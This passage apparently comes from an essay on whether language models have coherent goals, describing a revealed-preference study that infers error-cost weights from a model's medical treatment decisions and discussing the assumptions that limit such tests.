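One way around this is to infer the goal from the choices and then check whether it fits them all. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then look for the weights on different errors that best explain its decisions. For example, if a model treats a patient with a 10 percent chance of a disease, its decision implies that a missed case is at least nine times as bad as needless treatment.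 If it leaves a similar patient with a 30 percent chance untreated, the ratio can be at most about 2.3, so no single set of weights fits both decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, this work found only moderate consistency.

This test comes closer than the parrot questions to the full theorem about expected utility, because it involves the model's beliefs as well as its preferences. It also depends on more bridging assumptions. The probabilities a model states may not be the ones that guide its decisions, and the two patients may differ in some way that affects its choices but that the experimenter has left out. A poor fit could mean that the model has no stable goal, or only that one of these assumptions is false.
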